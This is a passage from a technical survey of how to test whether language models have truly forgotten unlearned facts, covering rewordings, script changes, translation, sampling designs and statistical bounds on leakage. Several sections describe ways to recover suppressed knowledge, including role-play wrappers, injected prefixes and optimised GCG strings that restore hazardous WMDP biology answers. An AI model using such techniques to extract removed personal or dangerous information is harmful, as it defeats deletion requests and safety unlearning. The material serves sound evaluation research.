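The widest survey of wordings so far is the Cross-lingual Unlearning Tensor, which Skow and colleagues released in September 2026. It sorts rewordings into 25 types, including the unchanged question as a control. Many types don't suit every question, so GPT-5.4 wrote only 52,916 rewordings of TOFU's 4,000 questions. The main measure is the probability a model gives the reference answer, adjusted for the answer's length.

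A small change in wording can greatly affect how likely an unlearned model is to give the correct answer. In one example, the correct answer scored 0.827 when the prompt was "Tell me the full name of the author born in Baku", followed by the birth date. It scored 0.621 when the prompt began "What is the full name" and put the date before the place. With the usual length adjustment, these scores are average probabilities per token, so small differences multiply over a whole answer. A twenty-token answer would have a probability of about 2.2% with the first wording and 0.007% with the second, so the first would produce that exact answer roughly 300 times as often.

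Skow and colleagues ranked the types by comparing them in pairs on questions that had both. A type wins a comparison if the model gives the correct answer a higher probability with that type's wording. They made these comparisons before and after unlearning with SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, and averaged the results over three model families.

| Type of rewording | Questions | Wins before unlearning | Wins after unlearning |
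| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modal verb | 28 | 77.7% | 67.6% |
| Subordinate clauses | 63 | 54.5% | 58.8% |
| Sentence form, such as a request for a question | 100 | 53.7% | 58.1% |
| Common synonyms | 91 | 52.1% | 47.4% |
| Synonyms that fit the context | 92 | 53.0% | 45.7% |
| Rearranged sentence structure | 89 | 37.3% | 44.2% |
| Active or passive voice | 26 | 38.8% | 43.0% |
| Word order | 80 | 37.6% | 41.7% |

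Rewordings with a modal verb, such as "can" or "would", leave the most access to forgotten answers in all three families. These wordings already had the highest win rate before unlearning, and that rate then fell by ten points, so the result doesn't show that unlearning has a special weakness for modal verbs. The wordings may stay close to the question the model learned from. The sample is also small, at 28 questions.

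The changes between the two columns fit the idea of suppressed strings better than the ranking does. Win rates fell during unlearning for rewordings that swap individual words and rose for all the types that rebuild the sentence, as expected if suppression spreads to near-copies of the original question and weakens as the structure changes. However, the shifts are only four to seven points for most types, and a win rate doesn't measure how large the difference in probability was. SimNPO may also differ from other methods here.

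### The same question in another script

Changing a question's script is an unusually clean test because it can keep every word the same. People write Hindi in both Devanagari, its native script, and Latin letters. The two versions sound the same when read aloud, but a model receives largely different tokens.

Skow and colleagues ran unlearning on questions in Romanised Hindi, keeping the answers in native script. For a question about an author's genre, the correct answer's score fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Romanised Hindi, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in native script. Testing only in Romanised Hindi would have made the unlearning look completely successful.

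The averages show the same pattern as that single question. Over 16 training runs and 318 facts, Skow and colleagues measured how much more unlearning suppressed the answer when the test used the same script as the unlearning than when it used the other script. The difference in negative log-probability was 6.05 for SimNPO and 8.26 for RMU, with narrow confidence intervals. These correspond to factors of about 420 and 3,900 in probability. The effect also appeared in the other direction, from native script to Romanised. A difference in meaning can't explain it, so these methods were suppressing a response to particular tokens.

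### Translation

Translating a question also keeps its meaning, but the result depends partly on how well the model handles the second language. A wrong answer in Wolof may mean that unlearning removed the fact or that the model never handled Wolof well. Skow and colleagues allow for this by comparing each unlearned model with the original and the retrained model in the same language. They tested 174 combinations of language and script, using models that had each learned and unlearned the TOFU facts in a single language. The table gives R, the percentage of excess leakage that remained.

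| Method | Same language | Question translated | Question and answer translated | Worst language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimNPO | 3% | 9% | 18% | 49% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 4% | −11% | 26% |
| RMU | 0% | 9% | 37% | 75% |

If only the question changes language, unlearning carries over well on average. In the Hindi runs, by contrast, changing the script left most of the access to forgotten answers in place. This difference may be partly because the Hindi runs stopped unlearning after a fixed 100 updates, while the others stopped at a set level of forgetting. Models retain more access when the answer must also be in another language, especially after RMU, though they had learned much less in that form before unlearning.

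Unlearning works even less well when a model has learned the same facts in several languages, as models trained on the web often do. In models that had learned TOFU in six languages, unlearning in English alone left full leaks in 55% of the generated answers, averaged over all six. Unlearning in every language reduced this to 14%, but raised the share of gibberish from 3% to 17%. The models had learned from a different set of strings in each language, and removing one set left much of the others intact.

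### Related questions that are not rewordings

Some tests go beyond rewording and ask for related knowledge. Wang and colleagues use the example of a model that must forget the answer "Prince William" to "Who is the son of Prince Charles?" They distinguish three kinds of harder question:

- **Replaced subject:** "Who is the son of Charles Philip Arthur George?"
- **Reversed relation:** "Who is the father of Prince William?"
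- **One further step:** "When is Prince Charles's son's birthday?"

The first question is a rewording only for someone who knows the prince's full name. A model that doesn't know it will fail, however much it remembers about the son. The reversed question has a different correct answer, Prince Charles, and the birthday question needs a second fact that may not be in the forget set. A correct reply to either suggests that the model still makes the connection it was meant to forget, but doesn't show that rewording brought back the original answer.

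The distinction between reworded questions and reversed or multi-step ones affects what a deletion request should cover. If the forget set contains somebody's address, the request plainly covers reworded questions about that address. Someone has to decide before the test whether the model should also forget who lives there. A model retrained without the forget set may still know the reversed or multi-step answer from the retain set, and in that case unlearning shouldn't remove it.

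Wang and colleagues tested 15 methods on three data sets, using questions of all these kinds, in the version of their paper presented in July 2026 at ACL, a conference on language processing. They conclude that unlearned models still recall paraphrased answers, meaning that the models express the forgotten fact in different words. This can happen even when the question hasn't changed. Their own method, PERMU, tries to prevent it by adding noise to the subject's name in the question, observing which answers become less likely, and training the model to suppress that whole group. PERMU improved forgetting of the original data by up to 50.4% and of the related knowledge by up to 40.7%.

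Testers can also change a question's format or deliberately attack the model, for example by turning the question into a sentence with a blank, offering several options, or wrapping it in a role-play. Zhai and colleagues tried about 11,200 such prompts from six families of attack. Averaged over the families, Nullify and the retrained model both leaked on 9.5% of prompts. But Nullify leaked more often than the retrained model on prompts with an injected prefix (22.2% compared with 8.7%) and less often on fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice prompts (3% compared with 21%).

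## How are reworded questions and repeated answers combined in one measurement?

The sampling test by Scholten and colleagues draws many answers to one wording of a question. Rewording tests change the question but often use only one answer to each version. Each kind of test can miss leaks that the other would find, so Cheng, Huang and Wang (2025), in *A Fully Probabilistic Perspective on Large Language Model Unlearning*, combined the two in a procedure called Fully Probabilistic Evaluation (FPE).

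### Sampling questions, then answers

Their motivating example is a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had learned TOFU and then unlearned 5% of it with NPO. When they asked for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on 08/09/1956, the model gave a wrong name, "Rashed Al-Kuwaiti". When they asked for the "complete name of the imaginary author" and wrote the date as 8th September 1956, it gave the right one, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The second wording may have worked because it is closer to the answer sentence in the training data, which also spells out the month and mentions a "fictitious author".

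For one question from the forget set, FPE has four steps:

1. Draw n questions from an input distribution, meaning the set of questions that ask for the same information, with the probability that the test draws each one.
2. Draw m answers to each question from the unlearned model.
3. Score all n × m answers for leakage.
4. Compute one summary of the scores, such as their mean.

In practice, a second language model produces the input distribution by rewording the original question. A filter then keeps only the rewordings that the unlearned model answers with at least as much certainty as the original. FPE reduces to the test by Scholten and colleagues when it uses only the original wording, and to the usual test when it also uses only a single greedy answer.

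Cheng and colleagues also require the result to be at least as high as the score on the original question alone. The maximum over all wordings always meets this requirement if the original is included, but the mean can fall short when the original is the most revealing wording. The filter is supposed to prevent this.

They compared FPE with the two older tests on the Harry Potter questions, using the same unlearned model as Scholten and colleagues and again checking the answers for keywords. Greedy decoding detected no leak. FPE found questions with a leakage probability above 0.6, which the output-only test (sampled answers to the original wording) had not rated as high-risk.

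This shows that the output-only test can understate exposure, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report n or m. One bad wording among many couldn't produce a mean above 0.6, so either most wordings produced leaks or the filter had removed many that didn't. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of rewording from the effect of the filter.

The paper's TOFU results don't settle this either, because they include no output-only scores for the same models. Both groups did test Phi-1.5 with 10% of TOFU as the forget set and ROUGE-L as the scorer. Of the four methods both tested, NPO had the best (lowest) ED score, which is the mean plus two standard deviations, in the output-only test, at 0.34, and the worst in FPE, at 0.44. RMU went from worst, at 0.81, to best, at 0.33. Since FPE should never give the same model a lower score than the output-only test,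 RMU's drop probably comes from different training settings, and NPO's rise may too.

### Which summary answers which question

Suppose a tester has five equally likely wordings of the door code question, with leakage rates of 0%, 0%, 0%, 2% and 60%. The test can then produce very different numbers for the same model.

| Summary | Value | Whose risk it describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 0% | One answer to a typical wording |
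| Mean | 12.4% | One answer to a random wording |
| Maximum | 60% | One answer to the most revealing wording |
| Ten attempts, same random wording | 24% | Someone who keeps resending one question |
| Ten attempts, new random wording each time | 73% | Someone who rephrases after every answer |
| Ten attempts, each wording twice | 85% | Someone who works through a list |

The 73% is 1 − (1 − 0.124)¹⁰, since each attempt with a fresh random wording has a 12.4% chance of a leak. The 24% is the average of the five wordings' chances of leaking within ten attempts, which are 0, 0, 0, 18% and almost 100%. People who stick to one wording have a three in five chance of picking one that never leaks, so their average chance of getting the code would level off at 40% even with unlimited attempts. Someone who kept rephrasing would almost certainly get it.

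Reisizadeh and colleagues criticised the test by Scholten and colleagues for averaging over single answers, which hides how leakage grows with repeated attempts. The published FPE scores have the same limitation, because they are means and standard deviations. A best-of-k summary such as leak@k would fix this, but the tester has to say whether the wording changes between attempts.

The two versions also need different estimators. For repeated attempts with one wording, the tester can estimate leak@k for each wording and average the results. For fresh wordings, the tester takes every set of k different wordings from the n, multiplies the shares of clean answers for the wordings in each set, averages these products and subtracts that average from one. This estimate is unbiased if the wordings are drawn independently. Pooling all n × m answers in the single-question estimator would give too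 low a value on average, because some sets of k answers would include several answers to the same wording, and these tend to be clean together.

Researchers who measure ordinary abilities face the same choice between maximum and average scores. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with many wordings of each task's instructions. It recommends the maximum for developers who will build a product around one fixed prompt, and the average for measuring how robust a model is. On a rhyming task, two models tied for the highest maximum, 0.74, but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15. In a leak test, the maximum corresponds to the prompt that would be most useful to an attacker.

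Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score, max × (1 − (max − mean)), which is highest when a model does well on all wordings. It doesn't work for leaks, because a model that leaks more can get a lower score. The five wordings above get 0.31, but a model that leaks every time on one wording and never on the other four gets 0.20, although its mean and maximum leak rates are both higher.

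A high quantile is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) interprets the 95% quantile of performance as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what an inexperienced user might get. For leaks, the 95% quantile would describe a skilled attacker's results without depending entirely on the single worst wording. But estimating it requires many wordings. With only the five above, the 80% quantile is 2% and every higher quantile is 60%, the maximum.

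Their method, PromptEval, makes quantiles affordable. It estimated performance across 100 prompt templates on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, for about the cost of two ordinary runs with one template each. It asks a small, balanced selection of the template and question combinations, then predicts the rest with the model

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

where θ measures how good the template is and β how hard the question is. In the basic version, a template that helps with one question therefore helps with all of them. A leak may instead depend on one particular wording of one particular question, as in the Kuwait City example, and the model would smooth this away. PromptEval therefore seems better suited to comparing types of rewording across a whole forget set than to finding the worst wording for one secret.

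The maximum can be too low because the tester may not draw the most revealing wordings. If 5% of all possible wordings are revealing, a sample of ten contains none of them 60% of the time. The maximum can also be too high by chance. Suppose the model leaks in 5% of its answers to each of 20 wordings, and the tester draws 20 answers per wording. The highest observed rate will be 15% or more in about four out of five tests. The tester can correct this second error by measuring the wording with the highest rate again on fresh answers. Mizrahi and colleagues give similar advice to developers who have picked their best prompt.

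### Why a thousand answers can be worth only twenty

FPE takes its summaries from Scholten and colleagues, whose bounds assume independent answers to one fixed question. In FPE, answers to the same wording share that wording's leakage rate, so their scores are correlated once the tester pools them, and the bounds no longer hold. Neither paper works out the consequences, but they follow from standard survey statistics.

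Suppose a model leaks unlearned information in 60% of its answers to 5% of wordings and never leaks it in response to the others, so the mean leakage rate is 3%. A tester draws ten wordings at random and samples 100 answers to each. In about 60% of such tests, the sample includes none of the wordings that cause leaks, so none of the 1,000 answers leaks. If the tester treats those answers as independent, the 95% upper confidence bound is 0.3%, a tenth of the true rate. The bound therefore falls below the true rate in about 60% of tests, when it should do so in at most 5%.

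To see how much information the answers contain, let σ_between² be the variance of the leakage rates across wordings, and σ_within² the average variance of the scores for a single wording. For yes/no scores, σ_within² is the average of p(1 − p) over all wordings, where p is the leakage rate. The mean of all n × m scores then has variance

σ_between²/n + σ_within²/(nm)

Drawing more answers to the same wordings shrinks only the second term. The correlation between two answers to the same wording is

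ρ = σ_between² / (σ_between² + σ_within²)

and the variance of the mean is larger than it would be for n × m independent answers by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten wordings, 100 answers to each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 50.5, so the 1,000 answers are equivalent to 1,000/50.5, or about 20, independent ones. More answers to the same ten wordings could never raise this number above n/ρ, which is 10/0.5 = 20. A correlation this high is plausible when a few wordings leak often and the rest hardly ever do. In the example with five wordings, it is 0.52.

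In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) warns about the same mistake in ordinary evaluations. A standard error computed from all pooled answers is wrong when several of them belong to the same question. The remedy is to average the answers to each question first, then compute the standard error from those averages. In FPE, the tester would do this for each wording.

The mistake can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller allowed for the shared passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The correlation in DROP comes from questions about the same text, but the formula is the same for repeated answers. *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing evaluations, uses it for repeated answers.

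Miller treats a test's questions as a random sample from a larger population, which adds uncertainty to the result. A forget set may instead contain every fact in a deletion request. If the tester asks about all of them, the uncertainty comes only from the wordings and the model's answers.

Corrected standard errors are still unreliable with few wordings. If all the answers to ten wordings are clean, the ten averages are zero and so is their standard error, as if the leak rate were known exactly. *Position* (2025) argues against the usual normal approximation for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points and offers a Bayesian alternative. This method assumes that the success rates of groups of questions follow a beta distribution, which it infers from the data. In a leak test, each wording would be one group. The method avoids an error of zero, but ten clean wordings contain little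 information about how much the rates vary, so the result depends heavily on the starting assumptions.

The TOFU summaries that Cheng and colleagues call bounds look like ordinary sample statistics. For gradient ascent on Llama 2 with 5% of TOFU as the forget set, they report a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A bound must allow for the possibility that the sample missed rare answers with the highest possible score, so a standard deviation bound as low as 0.05 would require roughly 100,000 answers per question, even if all the answers were independent.

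### Bounds that do cover many wordings

The simplest way to get a valid bound is to draw a new wording of the question for every answer. The wording-answer pairs are then independent, so the usual bound for yes/no outcomes applies to the mean leakage rate over the input distribution. *Lumos* (2025) describes this approach for certifying language model systems in general, which is to draw independent prompts from a stated distribution, count the successes and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval.

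If a tester draws m answers to each of n random wordings and all are clean, the bound for n clean answers, 1 − α^(1/n), also holds for the mean leakage rate. This is because a random wording is at least as likely to leak in m answers as in one. For ten wordings and 95% confidence, the bound is 26%, whether the tester draws one answer to each wording or a thousand. Increasing m can't improve the bound unless the tester assumes something about the wordings' leakage rates, because the revealing wordings might be ones that leak every time, and extra answers to other wordings don't show how common those are.

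If some answers leak, the tester can count the wordings with at least one leak and apply the Clopper-Pearson bound to that count. The result bounds the chance that m answers to one random wording include a leak. For example, if none of the ten answers to each of 300 wordings leaks, that chance is at most 1.0% with 95% confidence.

A tester with access to the token probabilities can also use a calculation instead of sampling answers. *BEAVER* (2025) repeatedly takes the most likely unchecked answer, partial or complete. If the answer is partial, it computes the probabilities of the possible next tokens, and if it is complete, it checks it for a violation. The total probability of the checked answers gives a lower and an upper limit on how often the model will break a rule for that prompt. These limits are certain, so the only statistical uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts.

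*BEAVER* applies this method to leaks of email addresses from the Enron corpus. Each prompt contained a system prompt designed to provoke a leak, five names with their addresses, and then a new name. A prompt counted as risky if the model had a more than 10% chance of producing an address from the leaked set. From 300 random prompts, the paper concludes with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in the distribution are risky for each of five open models. Raising the confidence to 99% reduces these lower bounds by only one or two percentage points.

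The 42% comes from ordinary models answering deliberate attacks, so it isn't evidence about unlearning. The method could be used on unlearned models with one change. When *BEAVER* can't classify a prompt, it counts the prompt as not risky, which makes sense for showing that a model is dangerous. To show that an unlearned model is safe, a tester would have to count such prompts as risky and report the upper end of the interval. The calculation also covers only short answers (at most 16 tokens in the privacy test) sampled at temperature 1.

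### How to split a query budget

For a fixed number of answers, the variance formula gives the lowest variance when there are as many wordings as possible. The table compares four ways to split 1,000 answers across wordings, assuming a correlation of 0.5.

| Wordings | Answers to each | Worth in independent answers | 95% bound if all are clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2 | 95% |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 26% |
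| 100 | 10 | 182 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

The bound in the first row is high because it covers all wordings. For the single wording the tester used, 1,000 clean answers still give a bound of 0.3%.

New wordings aren't free, however, because someone has to write each one and check that it still asks the same thing. If a wording costs as much as c answers, the most precise estimate of the mean for a given total cost comes from

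m = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ)

answers to each. Suppose a wording costs as much as 25 answers, the correlation is 0.5 and the whole budget would pay for 1,000 answers. The formula recommends five answers per wording, which leaves room for 33 wordings and is worth about 56 independent answers. One answer each to 38 wordings would be worth 38, and 100 answers each to eight wordings only about 16. When the correlation is lower, repeating a wording is more useful. At 0.1 the formula recommends 15 answers to each.

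The tester therefore needs to estimate the correlation before choosing a design. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recommends running a small pilot that varies everything the full test might vary, then calculating how much each addition to the test would reduce the error. For a leak test, the pilot needs at least two answers per wording, because with only one the tester can't tell whether the variation comes from the wordings or from sampling.

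On MMLU, Messing compared this approach with asking each question three times in the same wording. The repeated design had 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error, depending on the budget, mostly because it covered fewer questions. Four prompt wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the estimated average.

Wording can still matter in a leak test despite that small share. Averaging over many questions largely cancels effects specific to one question in one wording, but those effects remain when the test is for a single secret. Unlearning may also create such effects by suppressing particular strings.

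The best split also depends on what the tester wants to estimate. One or two wordings per question may be enough to estimate the average leakage rate over a whole forget set. If each of 400 questions had the same spread of rates as the door code example, sampling one answer to one random wording of each would estimate the average with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Estimating the rate for a single question that precisely would take 400 wordings.

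Finding the worst wording requires several answers to each one, and testing in two stages saves effort. With 1,000 answers, a tester could first draw five answers to each of 160 wordings. A wording that leaks 60% of the time would show at least one leak 99% of the time. One that leaks 2% of the time would usually be missed, since five answers would include a leak only 10% of the time. The remaining 200 answers could then go to the two most suspicious wordings, and only these later answers should count towards the estimates of their leakage rates.

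*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also finds a benefit from repetition when comparing two AI models against human ratings. It concludes that, for a fixed total number of responses, collecting as many as 100 per item can make the result more reproducible than collecting fewer per item on more items. This is consistent with the variance formula, which applies to estimating a mean. Some other measures depend on how the responses to each item vary, which a single response can't show.

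Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, propose a practical way to choose the number of wordings. They run a cheap reference model on 100 variants of a test, then look for the smallest number of randomly chosen variants whose scores usually match the mean and variance of all 100. They suggest allowing an error of at most 0.01 with 90% probability. The number needed differed between models and data sets, but a smaller Llama model gave a safe estimate for a larger one.

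This recipe can miss leaks because it treats the 100 variants as if they were all the possible ones. The error falls to zero as the subset approaches 100, even if none of the variants includes a revealing wording. The reference model would also have to be an unlearned one, because a model that still answers every wording correctly gives no evidence of which wordings unlearning failed to cover.

Beyond some point, improving the scorer helps more than adding wordings and answers. In a safety test that used language models as judges, Messing found that the choice of judge and its interactions accounted for 73% of the variance. Using three judges and three prompts cut the standard error by 49% but took nine times the resources of the original design. Adding two more prompts and eight repetitions cut it by another 5% and took 120 times the original resources.

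Computing time is often manageable. At the speed that Reisizadeh and colleagues reported for their one-billion-parameter model, generating and scoring 1,000 answers to each of 400 questions would take a little over three hours, although larger models would be slower. Writing enough rewordings is harder. To show with 95% confidence that the average leakage rate over the forget set is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 answers without a leak, each to a random wording of a randomly chosen question. To show the same for all 400 questions at once, the tester needs about 300 answers without a leak to each question, each to a newly drawn wording, which requires about 120,000 wordings in total. The tester does not need to correct for the number of questions, because if even one question leaked at a rate of 1% or more, there would be less than a 5% chance of getting 300 answers to it without a leak.

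## Which reworded questions make a fair test?

A model's parameters and decoding settings determine how likely each answer to a question is, so a tester can estimate those probabilities by sampling answers. The tester has to choose the distribution of questions, because nothing in the model determines how often people will word a request for a door code one way or another. Cheng and colleagues, whose procedure draws questions at random, call finding a suitable input distribution a "significant challenge".

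A second language model writes the rewordings, so a bound computed from the sample applies only to the distribution of questions that model would produce with its prompt and sampling settings. Language models usually write complete, correctly spelled sentences, and a low leakage rate on those doesn't rule out a leak when somebody types "door code pls".

### Whose questions the test represents

A tester can aim for the questions that ordinary users would ask, for questions that cover many forms, or for the questions most likely to cause a leak. The choice can change the result enormously. The five wordings of the door code question in the last section had leakage rates of 0%, 0%, 0%, 2% and 60%. With an invented pattern of use, the same model gets these results:

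| Questions | Weights of the five wordings | Leakage rate | What it estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As users would ask | 50%, 30%, 15%, 4%, 1% | 0.68% | How often ordinary use reveals the code |
| Equal coverage of forms | 20% each | 12.4% | How well unlearning carries over to other forms |
| The most revealing one | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% | 60% | What an attacker who knows the best wording gets from one answer |

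European regulators ask about both accidental and deliberate disclosure, so a test for them would need to report the disclosure rate in ordinary use as well as in the worst case. If testers publish the rate for each wording, readers can decide how much weight to give each one.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) recommends designing tests around how future users will interact with the model. A log of real questions would show this, but only the provider of a deployed chatbot has one, and it may contain nothing about the person who wants their data removed. TOFU has no ordinary users, because its questions are about fictional authors. A practical substitute would be to tell people which fact to look for and have them write their own questions without seeing the original question.

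Choosing fair questions also means choosing their format, since chatbot users rarely offer four options to pick from. Feng and colleagues took the first 100 questions from each subject in WMDP and searched for the shortest string that, added to a question, made the model answer correctly. They counted a success if the string was short enough. When the model only had to choose between four letters, RMU and NPO both lowered the success rate slightly. When it had to write out the answer, RMU lowered the rate on biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to raise it above the original model's. Testing only one format could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about the other.

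Covering many forms requires a list of them, such as the 25 types that Skow and colleagues used. Giving each type equal weight treats rare constructions and plain questions as equally common. Their collection has about 13 rewordings per question on average, but some questions allow more than others, so a simple average over all rewordings also gives those questions more influence. Averaging within each question first avoids this.

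One revealing question is enough to show that the model still has the knowledge, so a search for the worst case doesn't need a distribution of questions. But once a tester has picked questions because they leak, the share that leaks no longer estimates any rate, and the bounds for random draws don't apply. A search that finds nothing may have been a poor search. FPE's certainty filter makes its test somewhat more like a worst-case search.

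### The meaning and the correct answer must stay the same

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases as texts that have the same meaning but may differ in words and structure. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" are paraphrases, though they share no words. Deleting only "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses its meaning. Whether other pairs match depends on context. "We met at the club" means the same as "We met at the nightclub" only if the speaker doesn't mean a sports club, and "dislikes chihuahuas" may not mean "dislikes dogs", since the person may be fond of other breeds.

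Small shifts like these matter in a leak test because the scorer still uses the old reference answer. If the original question asks for a father's occupation and the answer is "dermatologist", a rewording that asks which field he works in changes the correct answer to "medicine". A model that replies "medicine" has revealed something, but a scorer that checks for the keyword "dermatologist" would record no leak.

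Rewording a date can also change its meaning. One example from Choi and colleagues changes a birth date from 05/11/1991 to May 11, 1991. But TOFU doesn't always put the month first. It gives the birth date of the author from Kuwait City as 08/09/1956, which the training answer spells out as the 8th of September. If 05/11/1991 also starts with the day, the reworded question describes somebody born six months too early. A model that retained information about the author might fail to connect it to the question, and the tester would mistake this for forgetting.

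A rewording that asks for something else has a modest effect on an average. If one rewording in ten does this and never brings out the secret, a true leakage rate of 5% is measured as 4.5%. A faulty rewording matters more in a small set, where it may be the only one with a new sentence structure.

### The wording must add no information

In the example that motivates FPE, the rewording changes "author" in the question to "imaginary author", which resembles "fictitious author" in the training answer. The reworded question therefore includes a fact that someone who hadn't seen the training data wouldn't know. The unlearned model repeated "imaginary author" before giving the correct name, so it wasn't reciting the training sentence word for word, but the hint may still have helped.

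A second example from Choi and colleagues is worse. It rewords a question about what Hsiao Yun-Hwa identifies as in terms of gender to "How does Hsiao Yun-Hwa classify herself regarding gender?" Because of the word "herself", a model that had never come across this author could answer "female" with some confidence. The scorer might not accept that, depending on the reference answer, but the question no longer tests only what the model remembers.

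A rewording that adds only one word can still give away the answer, so a tester can't assume that a short addition is harmless. Choosing between two equally likely answers takes one bit of information. Identifying a three-digit door code takes about ten, since there are 1,000 possible codes and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A single token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry up to about 15 bits.

Skow and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 both the TOFU question and its reference answer when asking it to reword the question. Seeing the answer probably helps the writer keep it unchanged, but also makes words from the answer more likely to slip into the question. It would be safer to write the rewordings without the answer and use the answer only to check them.

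Removing information can also make a question ambiguous. Without the birth date, a question about an author from Kuwait City might fit several people, and the model could give a correct name that isn't the one in the forget set.

Extra information in a question is sometimes justified. A former colleague looking for someone's address may know that person's age and employer, and a tester may want to measure this risk. The tester should report that result separately from the result for strangers, since it applies to people who already know something about the person.

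### The set must vary in more than synonyms

Replacing "full name" with "complete name" and "author" with "writer" gives a valid rewording, but it tests very little because most of the string stays the same. If unlearning suppresses particular strings, it may also suppress close copies, as Skow and colleagues' comparison of word swaps with rebuilt sentences suggested. A tester could draw 300 word swaps, see no leak, and get an upper confidence bound of 1% that is correct only for word swaps.

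A list of paraphrase types makes gaps like this visible. Skow and colleagues took theirs from a typology that Kovatchev, Martí and Salamó published in 2018. It includes spelling changes ("birth date" and "birthdate"), switches between active and passive voice, and splitting one sentence into several. The labels may be imprecise, since Wahle found that even advanced models struggle to break paraphrases down into types like these.

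Some tests add text to the prompt without rewording the question. Ding and colleagues put neutral phrases such as "This is a piece of news." before the original question, and their unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set was 10.4% with these phrases and 11.2% without them. This is a useful check on whether forgetting depends on how the prompt begins, but it can't replace rewording, because the model still receives the whole original question.

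### How studies write and check rewordings

Choi and colleagues publish their instructions in full. Their GPT model had to follow nine rules:

1. Keep the exact meaning.
2. Keep the correct answer identical.
3. Use clearly different words.
4. Change the structure of the sentence.
5. Copy no more than three words in a row.
6. Share as few tokens as possible with the original.
7. Add no information and remove none.
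8. Keep the type of question, such as who, what or when.
9. Return only the reworded question.

The prompt also warns against swapping a concept such as a genre, profession or nationality for a related one. These rules are sensible but hard to satisfy together, because replacing most of a question's words can easily change its meaning. The "herself" question shows what can go wrong. It adds information and turns a "what" question into a "how" question, although the rules forbid both. A strict reading of the rule about question types also excludes requests such as "Tell me the author's full name", which a real user might well type.

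The four studies differ in how many rewordings they use and how they check them.

| Study | Writer | Rewordings per question | Reported check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheng and colleagues | Unnamed language model | Not stated | Certainty of the unlearned model's answers |
| Choi and colleagues | GPT model with nine rules | 1 | Word overlap and embedding similarity |
| Ding and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 3 | None |
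| Skow and colleagues | GPT-5.4 with the reference answer | About 13 on average | General review of AI-assisted work, quality screening of translations |

Ding and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to vary the words while preserving the intent and the target information, but they don't describe checking whether it did. The filter that Cheng and colleagues use doesn't check meaning, and a question that gives away the answer could easily pass it.

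Choi and colleagues computed three scores comparing their 1,017 rewordings with the original questions. The rewordings cover 400 forget-set questions, 400 retain-set questions and 217 questions about real authors and the world. BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, averaged 0.205. A version of ROUGE-L that accounts for the length of both questions averaged 0.499. Embedding similarity averaged 0.929.

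The first two scores measure variety, so the only evidence on meaning is the embedding similarity, which is weak evidence. On TOFU answers, a reply with the wrong genre scored 0.826 because it was about the right topic, and a changed date or an added "herself" alters even less of the sentence. The "herself" question doesn't stand out on ROUGE-L either, since its overlap with the original is about 0.5, almost exactly the average. Choi and colleagues print three example pairs, and two have the possible faults described above. Three pairs are too few to estimate an error rate, but a person reading them can notice problems that the scores don't show.

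Another check is to ask the model the reworded questions before unlearning. If it can't answer a question then, a wrong answer after unlearning is no evidence of forgetting. With 5% of TOFU as the forget set, Choi and colleagues' model before unlearning answered 86.0% of the forget-set questions in their original wording but only 61.5% of the reworded ones. With 10% of TOFU, the figures were 84.5% and 67.0%. Faulty rewordings could explain part of the drop, but as in the test with 1% of TOFU, most of it probably occurs because the model learned each fact in a single wording.

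It is better to keep every rewording that a reader considers valid than to drop those that the original model fails. Dropping them would remove some faulty questions, but also valid ones worded very differently from the training text, and the remaining set would be closer to the original wording than the tester intended. The original model's score should be reported next to the unlearned model's.

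A random sample is enough to estimate how many rewordings are faulty. If a person reads 300 randomly chosen rewordings and finds no fault, the share of faulty ones is below 1% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for clean answers. A second reader is worthwhile because people make mistakes. Wahle reports a human accuracy of 78.4% for Wikipedia texts and 55.7% for scientific papers in detecting paraphrased plagiarism, a related and probably harder task.

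The tester should also read every wording with an unusually high leakage rate. In a set of 100 rewordings, one that gives away the answer adds at most one percentage point to the mean but can raise the maximum to 100%.

### When the question supplies the answer

A computer-optimised prompt can carry much more information than a careless rewording. In 2024, Łucki and colleagues attacked unlearned models with Enhanced GCG, which searches for a string of up to 100 tokens that brings back forgotten answers when placed before any question. They optimised the string on fewer than ten examples, and the unlearned model then answered almost 55% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. The usual interpretation is that the model still had the knowledge and the string released it.

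Feng and colleagues point out that the string could have contained the knowledge. The test has almost 1,300 questions with four options each, so specifying one answer takes two bits, and specifying 55% of them takes about

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.

A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold

100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits.

The string is therefore long enough in principle, but this calculation doesn't show that a search using a handful of questions could find and store the answers to more than a thousand others.

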